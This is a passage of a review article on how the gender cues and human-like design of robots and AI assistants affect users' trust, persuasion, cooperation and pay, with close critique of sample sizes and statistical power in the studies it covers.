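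Peng and colleagues then tested a robot with a "cute" face, with big eyes and round features, on 156 students and found no effect of gender. They recommend cute designs to businesses that want to avoid gender effects. But the students differed from the first group, met a real robot instead of imagining one, and saw gender in its face instead of its colour. Any of these changes could explain why the effect was absent, and the original effect may have been due to chance.

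### When a robot refuses

In all of these experiments, the robot asked something of the person. Jackson and colleagues (2020) instead studied a robot that refuses a person's request. Their study is the closest evidence from robots on how people judge an assistant that disagrees with them.

The 118 participants, 64 men and 54 women, watched videos of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a male or female name and voice. The robot explained the rules of Battleship to two people and supervised them while they played. When one player left the room to take a phone call, the other asked the robot to do something morally wrong, and it refused.

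Jackson and colleagues varied five things: the gender of the robot, of the person making the request and of the participant watching, the seriousness of the wrongdoing, and how strongly the robot refused. Participants rated how polite, harsh, direct and likable the robot was. There was no overall difference between the male and female robots on any of these ratings. According to Perugia and Lisy, however, there were several interactions:

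- **Strong refusals:** Men liked the male robot when it refused strongly, but not the female robot.
- **Who was asking:** Women preferred the robot to refuse a person of its own gender.
- **Matching:** Participants found a robot of their own gender less harsh.
- **Directness:** The male robot seemed too direct in a test before the refusals, but not when it was refusing.

Perugia and Lisy conclude that people like female robots less when the robots do not comply, just as they like women less when women do not comply. They see a similar pattern in an experiment by Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, in which children found a female robot's appearance less likable when it looked very angry, but found a male robot more likable when it did.

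Men disliked strong refusals by the female robot, which is the most relevant result for AI assistants. An assistant sometimes has to tell users that they are wrong or decline their requests. If men like the same refusal less in a female voice, a company that judged its assistant by how much users liked each reply would penalise equally justified refusals more under a female persona.

The evidence for this is fragile, though. Three of the five factors split participants into eight groups of about 15 people. Five factors also allow 31 main effects and interactions, which gives 124 possible results across the four ratings. About six of these would appear significant by chance at the conventional 5% level. Jackson and colleagues also did not check whether participants perceived the robot's gender as intended.

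Men liked male robots that refused men's requests to do something seriously wrong, but disliked female robots that refused women's requests to do something slightly wrong. This published contrast is also hard to interpret, because the two cases differ in the robot's gender, the requester's gender and the seriousness of the wrongdoing. Men might have disliked the female robots only because they objected to something minor.

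Even if the finding is real, it concerns likability. A man could dislike a female robot's refusal and still think it was right, or do as it said. The participants also watched the robot refuse someone else's immoral request, which is quite different from being told your own arithmetic is wrong. To find out whether persona changes how people take a correction, an experimenter would need to have the same assistant correct participants under male and female personas and record whether they changed their answers.

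### Matching the robot to the user

Studies conflict on whether designers could avoid the problem by giving each user a robot of their own gender. In an experiment with 58 people, Eyssel and colleagues (2012) found that participants felt psychologically closer to a robot with a voice of their own gender and were more willing to accept it. Siegel and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with men giving more money to the female robot and trusting it more.

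In the papers Perugia and Lisy reviewed, the effect of the robot's gender depended on the participant's gender for 16 measures. People responded better to a robot of their own gender on eight of these measures and to a robot of the opposite gender on the other eight.

Part of this even split comes from combining children with adults. Half of the results favouring matching came from children, who played more with a robot of their own gender and moved closer to it. Only one of the results against matching came from children. Among adults, four results favoured matching and seven favoured mismatching, but four of those seven came from one donation experiment by Siegel and colleagues. Without that experiment, the adult results would have favoured matching by four to three.

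Later studies have not found a consistent pattern either. Pitardi and colleagues (2022) found that customers felt more comfortable and more in control with a service robot of their own gender, but did not think better of the company. *Exploring the Impacts of Human-Robot Gender Match on Users’ Perceptions of Robots* (2025) analysed more than 1,100 survey responses about 23 robots and found no general advantage to matching or mismatching the robot's gender with the user's. People preferred the female robots overall, and women liked them most. That preference may not be about gender, because the robots differed in other ways and the female ones could have been more attractive or better made.

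### The user's own gender

Women and men may also differ in how much they trust robots, whatever the robot's gender. Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a security robot with a male voice. The robot let two men through a checkpoint, then fired a dazzling strobe light at a third, who seemed confused about why it had turned him away. Women were more willing than men to rely on the robot (3.89 versus 3.39). They also rated it higher on ability and benevolence, but not on integrity.

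The experiment had no female robot, so women may trust security robots more than men do, or they may trust male robots in particular more than men do. Gallimore and colleagues mention a third possibility, that men identified with the victims, who were all male. Separating these explanations would require male and female versions of the robot, and ideally male and female victims.

Women have been more positive about robots in some other experiments. In *Exercising with Baxter*, women agreed more strongly than men that they trusted the robot and would follow its example. In *Embarrassment in HRI*, women's opinions of a robot were 0.43 standard deviations higher than men's, although the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.84. But in the experiment by Ghazali and colleagues, men reported more trust in the robot adviser than women did, and Widder concluded from his review that men tend to engage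 with robots more.

The user's gender becomes a confounder if more women happen to meet one version of a robot than the other. Researchers could check for this by reporting how many men and women met each version, but many have not even reported the totals for the whole study. Widder cites a count of 190 papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction, of which only 106 gave the number of men and women who took part and only 21 included even a passing analysis by sex.

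### What experiments of this size could miss

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an experiment that compares the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

Here, d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A difference of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, 0.2 requires 392, and 0.1 requires 1,568.

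Working backwards from the sample size gives the smallest difference that an experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. The table does this for seven comparisons of trust in male and female robots, assuming equal groups:

| Experiment | People per version | Smallest difference with 80% power | Which robot people trusted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghazali and colleagues | 36 | 0.66 | No significant difference |
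| Bernotat and colleagues, 2017 | 42 | 0.61 | Female |
| Bryant and colleagues | 50 | 0.56 | No significant difference |
| Bernotat and colleagues, 2021 | 54 | 0.54 | Female |
| Tay and colleagues | 82 | 0.44 | No significant difference |
| Law and colleagues, smaller experiment | 99 | 0.40 | Male |
| Law and colleagues, larger experiment | 211 | 0.27 | No significant difference |

These figures are approximate because some experimenters used statistical adjustments that make a test more sensitive, but all seven experiments had far fewer than the 392 people per version needed to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Matching effects need even larger samples. Testing whether the robot's gender matters more to men than to women by 0.5 standard deviations takes about 500 people in total, four times as many as testing for an overall difference of that size.

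Small samples also exaggerate the effects that researchers do find. With 40 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.44 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.2, every significant result in the right direction would be more than twice that size. Zhu and colleagues reported a difference of half a standard deviation, which might shrink considerably in a larger experiment, even one without the problem of the two classrooms.

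The null results are hard to reconcile with a large, general preference for trusting male or female robots. If the difference Law and colleagues observed in their larger experiment was close to zero, its 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.19 standard deviations either way. The results are still compatible with a small preference, or with a large one that appears only in certain situations, such as health advice from an adult-like robot.

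A small preference could still matter for a system with many users. Suppose people follow a piece of advice only if their trust passes some threshold, and half of them currently follow it. Raising everyone's trust by 0.1 standard deviations would increase the share who follow it to about 54%, or 40,000 more people in every million. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting such a change in trust would need 3,136 participants, nearly as many as the 3,744 people who took part in all the gender experiments that Perugia and Lisy reviewed.

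## Do the same effects appear with conversational AI?

Some do. As with robots, perceived gender seems to make little difference on average, at least to how persuasive an AI is. But several experiments found that it changes how people treat an assistant in particular situations. People expect AI partners labelled "female" to be more cooperative, and they find very feminine assistants less credible on stereotypically masculine tasks. In a virtual office, people gave a female avatar less money than a male one for the same work.

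Conversational AI also allows better-controlled experiments than human speech does. Men and women may phrase arguments differently as well as sound different, and even trained actors struggle to keep such differences out of a live conversation. A language model can write its replies without any information about the voice that will read them, so an experimenter can change only the voice.

### Political arguments by phone

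Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues tested this in AI phone calls with about 4,300 American adults. According to *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026), participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss one of these issues with an AI caller that had a male or female voice. They balanced the two voice groups by participants' gender and political party.

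During the call, software transcribed the participant's speech, sent it to GPT-4o and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). Within two or three minutes, the AI asked for the participant's opinion and then argued for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be dealing with AI, although it did not identify itself as AI during the call.

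All the callers had the same prompt, according to the team's project page, *The Sound of Persuasion*. GPT-4o could still have replied differently if participants spoke differently to a female voice, but the voice would have caused any such difference.

On average, the calls moved people towards the position the AI defended. Male and female voices did not differ significantly in how much they persuaded people. Earlier research had given some reason to expect male voices to be more persuasive. In two experiments from 2015 that Dolan mentions, voters tended to prefer candidates with lower voices, which they associated with strength and competence.

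This null result is much more informative than those from the robot experiments. If about 2,150 people heard each kind of voice, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. The largest robot experiment on trust, with 211 people per version, could reliably detect only differences of 0.27 or more. Using 14 voices also makes the result less likely to depend on one unusually pleasant or unpleasant voice, a problem that weakened Hackney and colleagues' study of extroverted and introverted voices.

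However, the experiment measured changes in opinion, not trust. A participant could find a caller untrustworthy and still accept a good argument. The result may also have more to do with AI than with gender, because people who know a voice is synthetic may give it less weight as a sign of authority. A human caller with the same voice might have got a different response.

### Role congruity theory

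The two topics let the researchers look for a subtler effect. The psychologists Alice Eagly and Steven Karau proposed role congruity theory in 2002 to explain prejudice against female leaders. According to the theory, people judge someone in a role less favourably when their expectations about that person's gender clash with their expectations about what the role requires.

The theory predicts two kinds of penalty for women in roles that people see as masculine. People will think a woman less suited to the role, and they will judge her more harshly than a man for doing what it requires, such as giving orders. Dolan explains that people often see education, health care and aid to the poor as feminine political issues, and crime, the economy and defence as masculine ones. The theory therefore predicts that people will treat a female voice as less authoritative on defence than on aid to the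 poor.

*The Sound of Persuasion* reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and none for male voices. The published article in *PNAS* is much more cautious. According to Век, female voices were slightly less persuasive in some cases when they defended positions associated with men, but this result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

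The penalty is therefore only a tentative finding in the published version. It comes from an exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns without committing to one prediction in advance. A dataset like this can be divided by voice, topic, position, party and the listener's gender, and some of those comparisons will appear significant by chance.

Dividing the 4,300 people by voice, topic and position also leaves only about 540 in each of eight groups, if the groups are equal in size. Comparing a male and a female voice for one position on one topic would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily miss a smaller penalty.

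The AI also always argued against the participant's own view, so a female voice defending military spending, for example, spoke to people who had doubts about it. Comparing it with a male voice making the same case is still fair, because the researchers assigned the voices at random. But a penalty found this way might not apply to listeners who were undecided or already agreed.

### Cooperation with labelled partners

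Gender clearly affected cooperation in an experiment where participants had little other information about their partner. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) recruited 402 people in the UK to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player scores 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both refuse. A player who refuses while the other cooperates scores 100. Points were worth money, so participants always had a reason to refuse.

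After two practice rounds, each participant played once with each of eight partners. A label described each partner as a human or a bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The partners were not real. Software chose their moves at random, so differences in results between labels could not come from differences in skill.

Participants cooperated with 55.0% of the AI partners labelled "female" and 40.3% of those labelled "male". The rates for the other two labels fell in between, at 47.5% for non-binary and 48.5% for no gender. The gap between female and male was larger for supposedly human partners, with cooperation rates of 62.2% and 39.1%.

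The choice to cooperate depends on more than trust. Someone might refuse because they distrust the partner and expect a refusal, or because they expect the partner to cooperate and want to exploit that to get the 100 points. Both refusals produce the same score, so the scores alone don't show that people trust female AI more.

To separate them, Bazazi and colleagues asked participants in every round to predict the partner's choice. The percentages they report for human and AI partners combined make it possible to calculate how many participants expected cooperation, and how many of those took advantage of it:

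| Partner's label | Participants who expected cooperation | Participants who cooperated | Participants who refused, among those who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 59% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 66% | 50% | 34% |
| No gender | 61% | 49% | 31% |

The largest difference was in what participants expected. They were 33 percentage points more likely to expect cooperation from a female partner than from a male one, but only 19 points more likely to cooperate with a female partner themselves. The gap in cooperation was smaller because some participants who expected a female partner to cooperate took advantage of her.

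Bazazi and colleagues conclude that participants tended to exploit female-labelled AI and distrust male-labelled AI. The evidence of distrust is strong, but the evidence of exploitation depends on how it is measured. Of the participants who refused to cooperate with a female partner, 48.6% had expected her to cooperate, compared with 18.4% of those who refused to cooperate with a male partner. But participants who expected cooperation were equally likely to exploit female and male partners. Participants exploited more female partners largely because they expected more of them to cooperate.

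The pattern in the table may not hold for AI partners, since the table combines them with human ones. Exploitation accounted for a larger share of refusals with female AI than with any other kind of partner. Participants also exploited AI more often overall, in about 21% of their rounds with AI compared with 14% of their rounds with supposed humans.

The kind of trust also matters. Participants who expected a female bot to cooperate were predicting that it would be generous, and had no reason to consider whether it was knowledgeable or truthful. Similarly, a user might expect an assistant with a female persona to be accommodating, and so demand more of it, without being more likely to believe its answers.

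The instructions may have strengthened the effect. They said that the bots had learned the game by watching humans and playing one another, and that each had then identified with a gender based on this experience. Participants could reasonably have taken the gender label as a clue to how a bot played, whereas a commercial assistant's voice setting gives users no such clue.

### Pay for the same work

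The preference for female AI reversed when people had to share money with an assistant they had worked with. Mary Hausfeld of the University of Limerick and other researchers had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality with AI assistants. Landymore (2026) reports in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* that one assistant appeared as a human-like avatar sitting beside the participant, either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. Hausfeld said the technology behind the agents was "exactly the same".

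*Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins* (Loupia, 2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant named Johan helped 93 of the participants and one named Johanna helped 96. When participants divided four Swiss francs between themselves and the assistant, they gave Johanna an average of 42 centimes less than Johan. *Исследование* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that both men and women paid her less.

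The difference that news reports describe as "10.25% less" must be a percentage of the four-franc pot, not of Johan's pay. A 10.25% share of four francs is 41 centimes, which matches the reported 42-centime gap apart from rounding. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, he would have received 4.10 francs, more than the whole pot.

The pay gap was therefore larger than it seems from the headlines. For example, if Johan received half the pot, he got 2 francs and Johanna got 1.58, which is 21% less.

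The evidence on trust is weaker. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) reports that people also tended to trust male-presenting agents more. Landymore instead describes a difference in trust between the human-like avatars and two plainer assistants. A gap in pay does not imply a gap in trust, because people could rely on Johanna's work just as much and still think it deserved less pay.

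Participants also rated Johanna as less human-like than Johan, which could explain part of the result. They gave more money to the human-like avatars than to the plainer assistants, so Johanna may have received less because her avatar was less convincing. That would be an effect of gender if people see female avatars as less human-like in general, but not if the designers simply made Johan's avatar better.

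An experiment with only one avatar of each gender cannot distinguish between these explanations. Bazazi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw female bots as more human-like than male ones, which makes the general explanation less likely. Testing several male and female avatars, as Busby and colleagues did with voices, would show whether the pay gap is specific to Johan and Johanna.

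### Credibility and the task

*Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the task matters. Participants evaluated assistants that appeared male or female and performed a stereotypically masculine or feminine task. Videira and DeAndrea measured credibility as a combination of competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

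Participants showed no overall preference for female assistants. But they found assistants they saw as very feminine the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The credibility of assistants they saw as masculine did not depend on the task.

This finding is based on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was, which an experimenter can influence but cannot randomly assign. People with strong gender stereotypes may be more likely to see a female assistant as very feminine and also to doubt its advice on a masculine task. The result might therefore reflect differences between participants as much as differences between assistants.

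Gender seems to matter less if the task has no obvious stereotype. *How Social Cues Influence the Perception of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Brünker, Hofeditz and Lekscha, 2025) tested assistants for digital work on 179 people in three conditions. Gender cues made an assistant seem more likeable and more competent, but the study found no difference between male and female cues. With about 60 people per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a modest preference for either gender.

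Participants may have responded better to an assistant of either gender because a male or female avatar makes it look more like a person. A company that compared a gendered assistant with a plain one could therefore see a difference in perceived competence even if its users had no preference between male and female assistants.

Gender can also affect whether people let an assistant act for them. Yang, Palma and Drichoutis ran two online experiments in which participants could delegate a search to a virtual assistant or to a human with identical characteristics. Participants delegated more often to the virtual assistant. The assistant's gender affected how often they delegated and, through that, how well off they ended up, but these effects came entirely from women.

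Participants bore the consequences of their choice, so the choice is closer to compliance than a credibility rating is. After dealing with a poor male assistant, participants were also slightly less likely to choose a male human.

### AI managers and interviewers

In most of these experiments, the AI was an assistant or an equal. People may respond differently to an AI that makes decisions about them. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025), teams of three worked under a manager who chose one member for an award. The manager was human or AI, and was presented as male, female or without a gender.

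At first, participants had no strong preference between the managers. After the award, winners rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair than losers did. Winners responded more positively to male managers, while losers were particularly critical of female ones, especially the female AI.

The decision's outcome thus affected trust in the manager who made it, and gender affected how strongly people reacted. This resembles the second penalty in role congruity theory, in which people judge a woman more harshly than a man for the same act. The finding also matters for assistants that have to disappoint their users. A user who has just learned that their business plan will not work is in a similar position to a team member who has missed an award, although the user can check whether the assistant is right.

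An assistant's own mistakes may have a different effect. Cui and Yasseri cite research in which men preferred a feminine voice to a masculine one when a voice assistant apologized for an error. Apologizing fits the stereotype of women as considerate, whereas denying someone an award does not.

Gender is only one part of how an avatar looks. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge AI interviewers that share their gender, their race, both or neither. People were more likely to perceive ethnic bias when the interviewer was of a different race. Interviewers that shared only one of the two characteristics seemed less fair than those that shared both or neither.

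That last result is surprising, because one would expect a partial match to fall in between. It suggests that the effect of matching an avatar's gender to the user's can depend on the rest of the avatar's appearance. An experimenter who tested male and female avatars of only one race could miss this dependence.

### How well does role congruity explain the results?

Role congruity theory can explain why average effects are small. Suppose a female voice is 0.1 standard deviations less persuasive than a male voice on defence, and 0.1 more persuasive on aid to the poor. If half the calls are about each topic, the average difference is zero, even though the voice's gender affects persuasion in every call.

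But the average would also be zero if the voice never mattered. A missing average effect is therefore no evidence for the theory by itself. The evidence has to come from differences between tasks, and these vary across the experiments:

| Experiment | Average difference between male and female | Did it depend on the task or position? |
|---|---|---|
| Busby and colleagues, persuasion | Not significant | Slightly, in an exploratory analysis |
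| Videira and DeAndrea, credibility | No overall preference for female | Yes, for very feminine assistants |
| Brünker and colleagues, likeability and competence | None found | Only digital work |
| Johan and Johanna, pay | Male received more | Only office tasks |
| Bazazi and colleagues, cooperation | Female received more | Only one game |

Only the first two experiments compared tasks or positions with different stereotypes, and only Videira and DeAndrea found a clear effect. Jones and Zellou's tutoring experiment counts against the theory because it did not reproduce the stereotype that Nass and colleagues reported in 1997.

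Videira and DeAndrea found that a masculine assistant did not lose credibility on feminine tasks, and *The Sound of Persuasion* reports no penalty for male voices either. This asymmetry does not fit a simple rule that personas should match their tasks, which would penalize masculine assistants too. Eagly and Karau developed their theory to explain prejudice against women in leadership, so it predicts less about men in feminine roles.

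One possible explanation is that people see AI as male by default, as they did in several of Wong and Kim's studies. A masculine assistant would then seem ordinary whatever it did, while a very feminine one would draw attention to its gender. Adding an assistant without gender cues to Videira and DeAndrea's experiment would test this. If the explanation is right, people should find that assistant about as credible as the masculine one on both kinds of task.

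The theory does not explain the other two results well. Office tasks are not obviously masculine, so there was no clear clash to penalise in Johanna's case. A better explanation may be that people value any work less if they think a woman did it. This fits the earlier experiment in which participants guessed that "James" would cost more than an equally good "Julie".

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants seem to have used gender to predict behaviour. They expected female partners to cooperate, and according to Bazazi and colleagues, women do tend to cooperate more than men. This expectation is a stereotype, but it doesn't involve a mismatch between a person and a role.

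Together, these experiments suggest that people draw on gender stereotypes when they judge an AI, and that which stereotype they use depends on the question they are considering. The experiments support this looser claim better than they support role congruity, but it is harder to test because almost any difference between male and female personas would fit it. Role congruity makes a prediction that could fail, and the phone experiment, the largest test so far, gave it only weak support.

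### Comparison with robots

The results for robots and conversational AI agree most closely on the average effect of gender. Most robot experiments found no overall difference, but many were too small to rule out a modest one. The phone experiment could detect smaller differences. If the difference it observed was close to zero, its 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.06 standard deviations either way. A larger average advantage for male or female voices is therefore unlikely, at least for short political arguments.

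Tay and colleagues found that trust in a robot did not depend on whether its gender suited its job, but Videira and DeAndrea found that an assistant's credibility could depend on the task.

Part of the reason may be that most robot experiments compared a male version with a female version, so they averaged over people who saw the female robot as very feminine and people who barely noticed its gender. If a fifth of participants saw the female robot as very feminine, and only they trusted it less, by 0.5 standard deviations, the average difference would be 0.1 standard deviations. None of the robot experiments could have reliably detected a difference that small.

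The findings conflict most when money is involved. People donated more often to the female-voiced robot in the experiment by Siegel and colleagues, and people cooperated more with AI labelled female, but Johanna received less money than Johan. However, Johanna's money was a reward for work already done, whereas the robot asked for a donation to a cause, and cooperating in the game meant giving up a chance to earn more at the partner's expense. People may be more generous to a female persona when it needs their help or goodwill, but still value its work less. No experiment has tested both effects with the same assistant.

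The user's own gender does not explain why the studies disagree. Men accounted for most of the extra donations to the female robot, while Yang and colleagues found gender effects on delegation only among women. Men and women both favoured female AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where women cooperated with 61% of female-labelled bots and 44% of male-labelled bots, and men with 48% and 36%. Both groups favoured Johan in the virtual office.

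## Does a more human-like assistant earn more trust?

People often trust robots more when they are more human-like, but the average effect is small. In a large experiment on chatbots in six countries, a more human-like design led people to write more messages but did not raise their trust overall. A smaller experiment suggests this is because people trust a chatbot mainly when it seems competent, and a chatbot can seem more human without seeming more competent.

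### Robots

*A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but that average includes many outcomes besides trust, mostly perceptions of the robot. Human-like design did not improve perceived safety, empathy or task performance. It helped consistently when the robot had a social role, but not in other kinds of work.

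Xu and colleagues analysed trust separately. Their 44 estimates cover 4,147 participants, and each compares the most human-like version of a robot in an experiment with the most machine-like one. Some experimenters had reported only that a result was not significant, without giving its size. Xu and colleagues first counted those results as zero and then left them out, so several of their figures are ranges. They reported correlations (r), which convert to differences in standard deviations (d) if the groups are of equal size:

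d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

| What the experimenters made more human-like | Number of estimates | Correlation with trust | Difference in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cue | 44 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| Appearance | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Facial expression and gaze | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Movement | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

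Voice and appearance, two of the main parts of a persona, had the smallest effects. The confidence interval for appearance includes zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that human-like looks may have lost their novelty, or that people expect machine-like assistants to be objective, which would offset some of the benefit of a human face.

The effects were larger when the robot was in the room than when participants saw it on a screen. Most AI assistants have no physical body, so these averages may overstate the effect of giving them a human-like avatar. University students also responded less than other people, which matters because many experiments rely on students.

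Weak evidence from 20 pooled studies suggests that human-like features may reduce children's trust in a robot's competence, perhaps because a robot that looks or acts like a person raises expectations that it then fails to meet. The effect appeared when researchers analysed trust in competence together with social trust, such as willingness to tell the robot a secret, but not when they analysed competence alone. A typical study in the pool also had only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers found.

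### The uncanny valley

The best-known reason to expect human-likeness to backfire is the "uncanny valley", which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and suddenly seem creepy. If the likeness became perfect, people would like them again. On a graph, this drop in liking forms a valley. Mori also thought that movement would deepen the valley, making a moving android more disturbing than a still one.

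Mori based his graph on personal experience, not data. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* tests the graph by combining 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. All the studies used the Godspeed questionnaire, which has separate scales for how human-like and how likeable a robot seems, usually scored from 1 to 5.

Consistent with the first part of Mori's curve, robots that seemed more human-like were also more likeable on average, although human-likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in likeability. Likeability levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the human-likeness scale but did not drop. Movement made robots seem more human-like, but it did not affect their likeability or the shape of the curve.

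The lack of a drop is not evidence against the uncanny valley, because hardly any of the robots were human-like enough to test for it. The median human-likeness score was 2.61, the highest was 4.14, and almost none were above 3.5. A third of the evaluations were of NAO, a small plastic robot that clearly looks like a machine. Even the levelling off is uncertain, because there are very few data where it occurs.

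The analysis also compared different robots in different studies, so the more human-like ones may have been more likeable because they were newer or better made. Likeability is also different from trust, since a person might find an android creepy and still follow its directions.

People liked talking robots more than mute ones but did not see them as significantly more human. This finding is a caution for research on assistants, because a human feature can improve ratings without making the machine seem more like a person.

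### A chatbot in six countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,500 people who chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday topics such as food. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

The first of their two studies, which had no experimental conditions, measured how human the same chatbot seemed to 1,100 people in ten countries after about four minutes of conversation. Almost 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.98 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

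Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective, and 22% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked about it. These percentages are rough, because a language model categorized the answers and even human coders often disagreed on the categories. Still, they suggest that questionnaires can prompt people to attribute qualities to a chatbot that they would not otherwise have considered.

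The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. It tested four versions of a chatbot, which combined a human-like or machine-like design with high or low sociability. The human-like versions had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent) and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The machine-like versions had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The more sociable versions expressed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable ones kept to facts and the task.

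Participants rated the version with both human-like features 0.386 points higher on human-likeness than the version with neither. The design alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181. These sum to almost exactly the combined effect, so there was no sign that either feature made the other more effective. Participants did not see the most human-like version as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

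Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust through behaviour, using a trust game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that number and chose how many to return. A participant who sent all 100 points and got back half of the 300 would finish with 150, while one who sent nothing would keep 100.

Participants sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 either way. Their questionnaire answers showed no general rise in trust either. But people who talked to the most human-like version sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages, so the design did affect their behaviour.

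This is good evidence that making a chatbot moderately more human-like does not raise trust much in casual conversation, but weaker evidence that human-likeness has no effect at all, because the four versions did not differ much in how human they seemed. The 0.386-point rise in perceived human-likeness was about a third of a standard deviation. If trust rose by 0.3 standard deviations for every standard deviation of human-likeness, trust in the most human-like version would have risen by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error. GPT-4o is also sociable by default, so even the "machine-like" version may have seemed fairly human.

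The trust game may not have measured the kind of trust that matters most for an assistant, which is trust that its answers are true. Participants instead had to judge whether the chatbot would share its points. They also knew that it aimed to maximise its own points, which gave them good reason to be wary however friendly it seemed.

### Differences between countries

In Brazil, participants reported more trust in the more human-like chatbot. In Japan, participants reported less trust in the version with the human-like design but not the sociability. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that culture determines whether human-like design raises or lowers trust.

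The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence against a general rise. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more. Comparing three versions with the least human-like one in six countries requires 18 tests of self-reported trust, and about one would be significant by chance even if there were no real effects. The changes that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe in Brazil and Japan were in questionnaire answers, not in the points people sent. They call these analyses exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about any one country.

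They suggest that the Japanese result could be an uncanny valley effect, in which people who are familiar with human-like machines notice when one falls short. However, although the paper's summary states that the human-like versions reliably increased perceived human-likeness in all the countries, the increase for the most human-like version was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. If Japanese participants barely noticed that the chatbot had become more human-like, it is hard to see how it could have become too human for them. They may instead have disliked emojis, informal language or slower replies from a chatbot they had just met.

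Translation could also explain differences between countries. The experimenters wrote the chatbot's instructions in English and had it reply in the local language. An "informal tone" that seems friendly in Portuguese might seem rude in Japanese, which has separate polite and casual verb forms. The results would then differ between the two countries because participants had received different treatments, even if they valued human-likeness equally.

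### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied qualities that might make an assistant seem human-like or lead people to trust it, which is one way to find out why human-likeness and trust don't always go together. Their 115 participants, most of them young adults, had more than 2,000 exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0.

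For 58 participants, the instructions to the model varied its warmth and its competence. For the other 57, they varied two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Each quality had three levels (minimal, medium and maximal), and each participant tried all nine combinations of their two qualities. They rated every combination on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how the ratings changed between the minimal and maximal levels:

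| Quality | Change in perceived human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |

People do not appear to trust a chatbot simply because it seems human. Competence had almost four times as much effect on trust as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without increasing trust.

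The findings also help explain why the human-like chatbot in the six-country experiment did not seem more competent. They agree with the robot studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled, where performance was more closely related to trust than human-likeness was.

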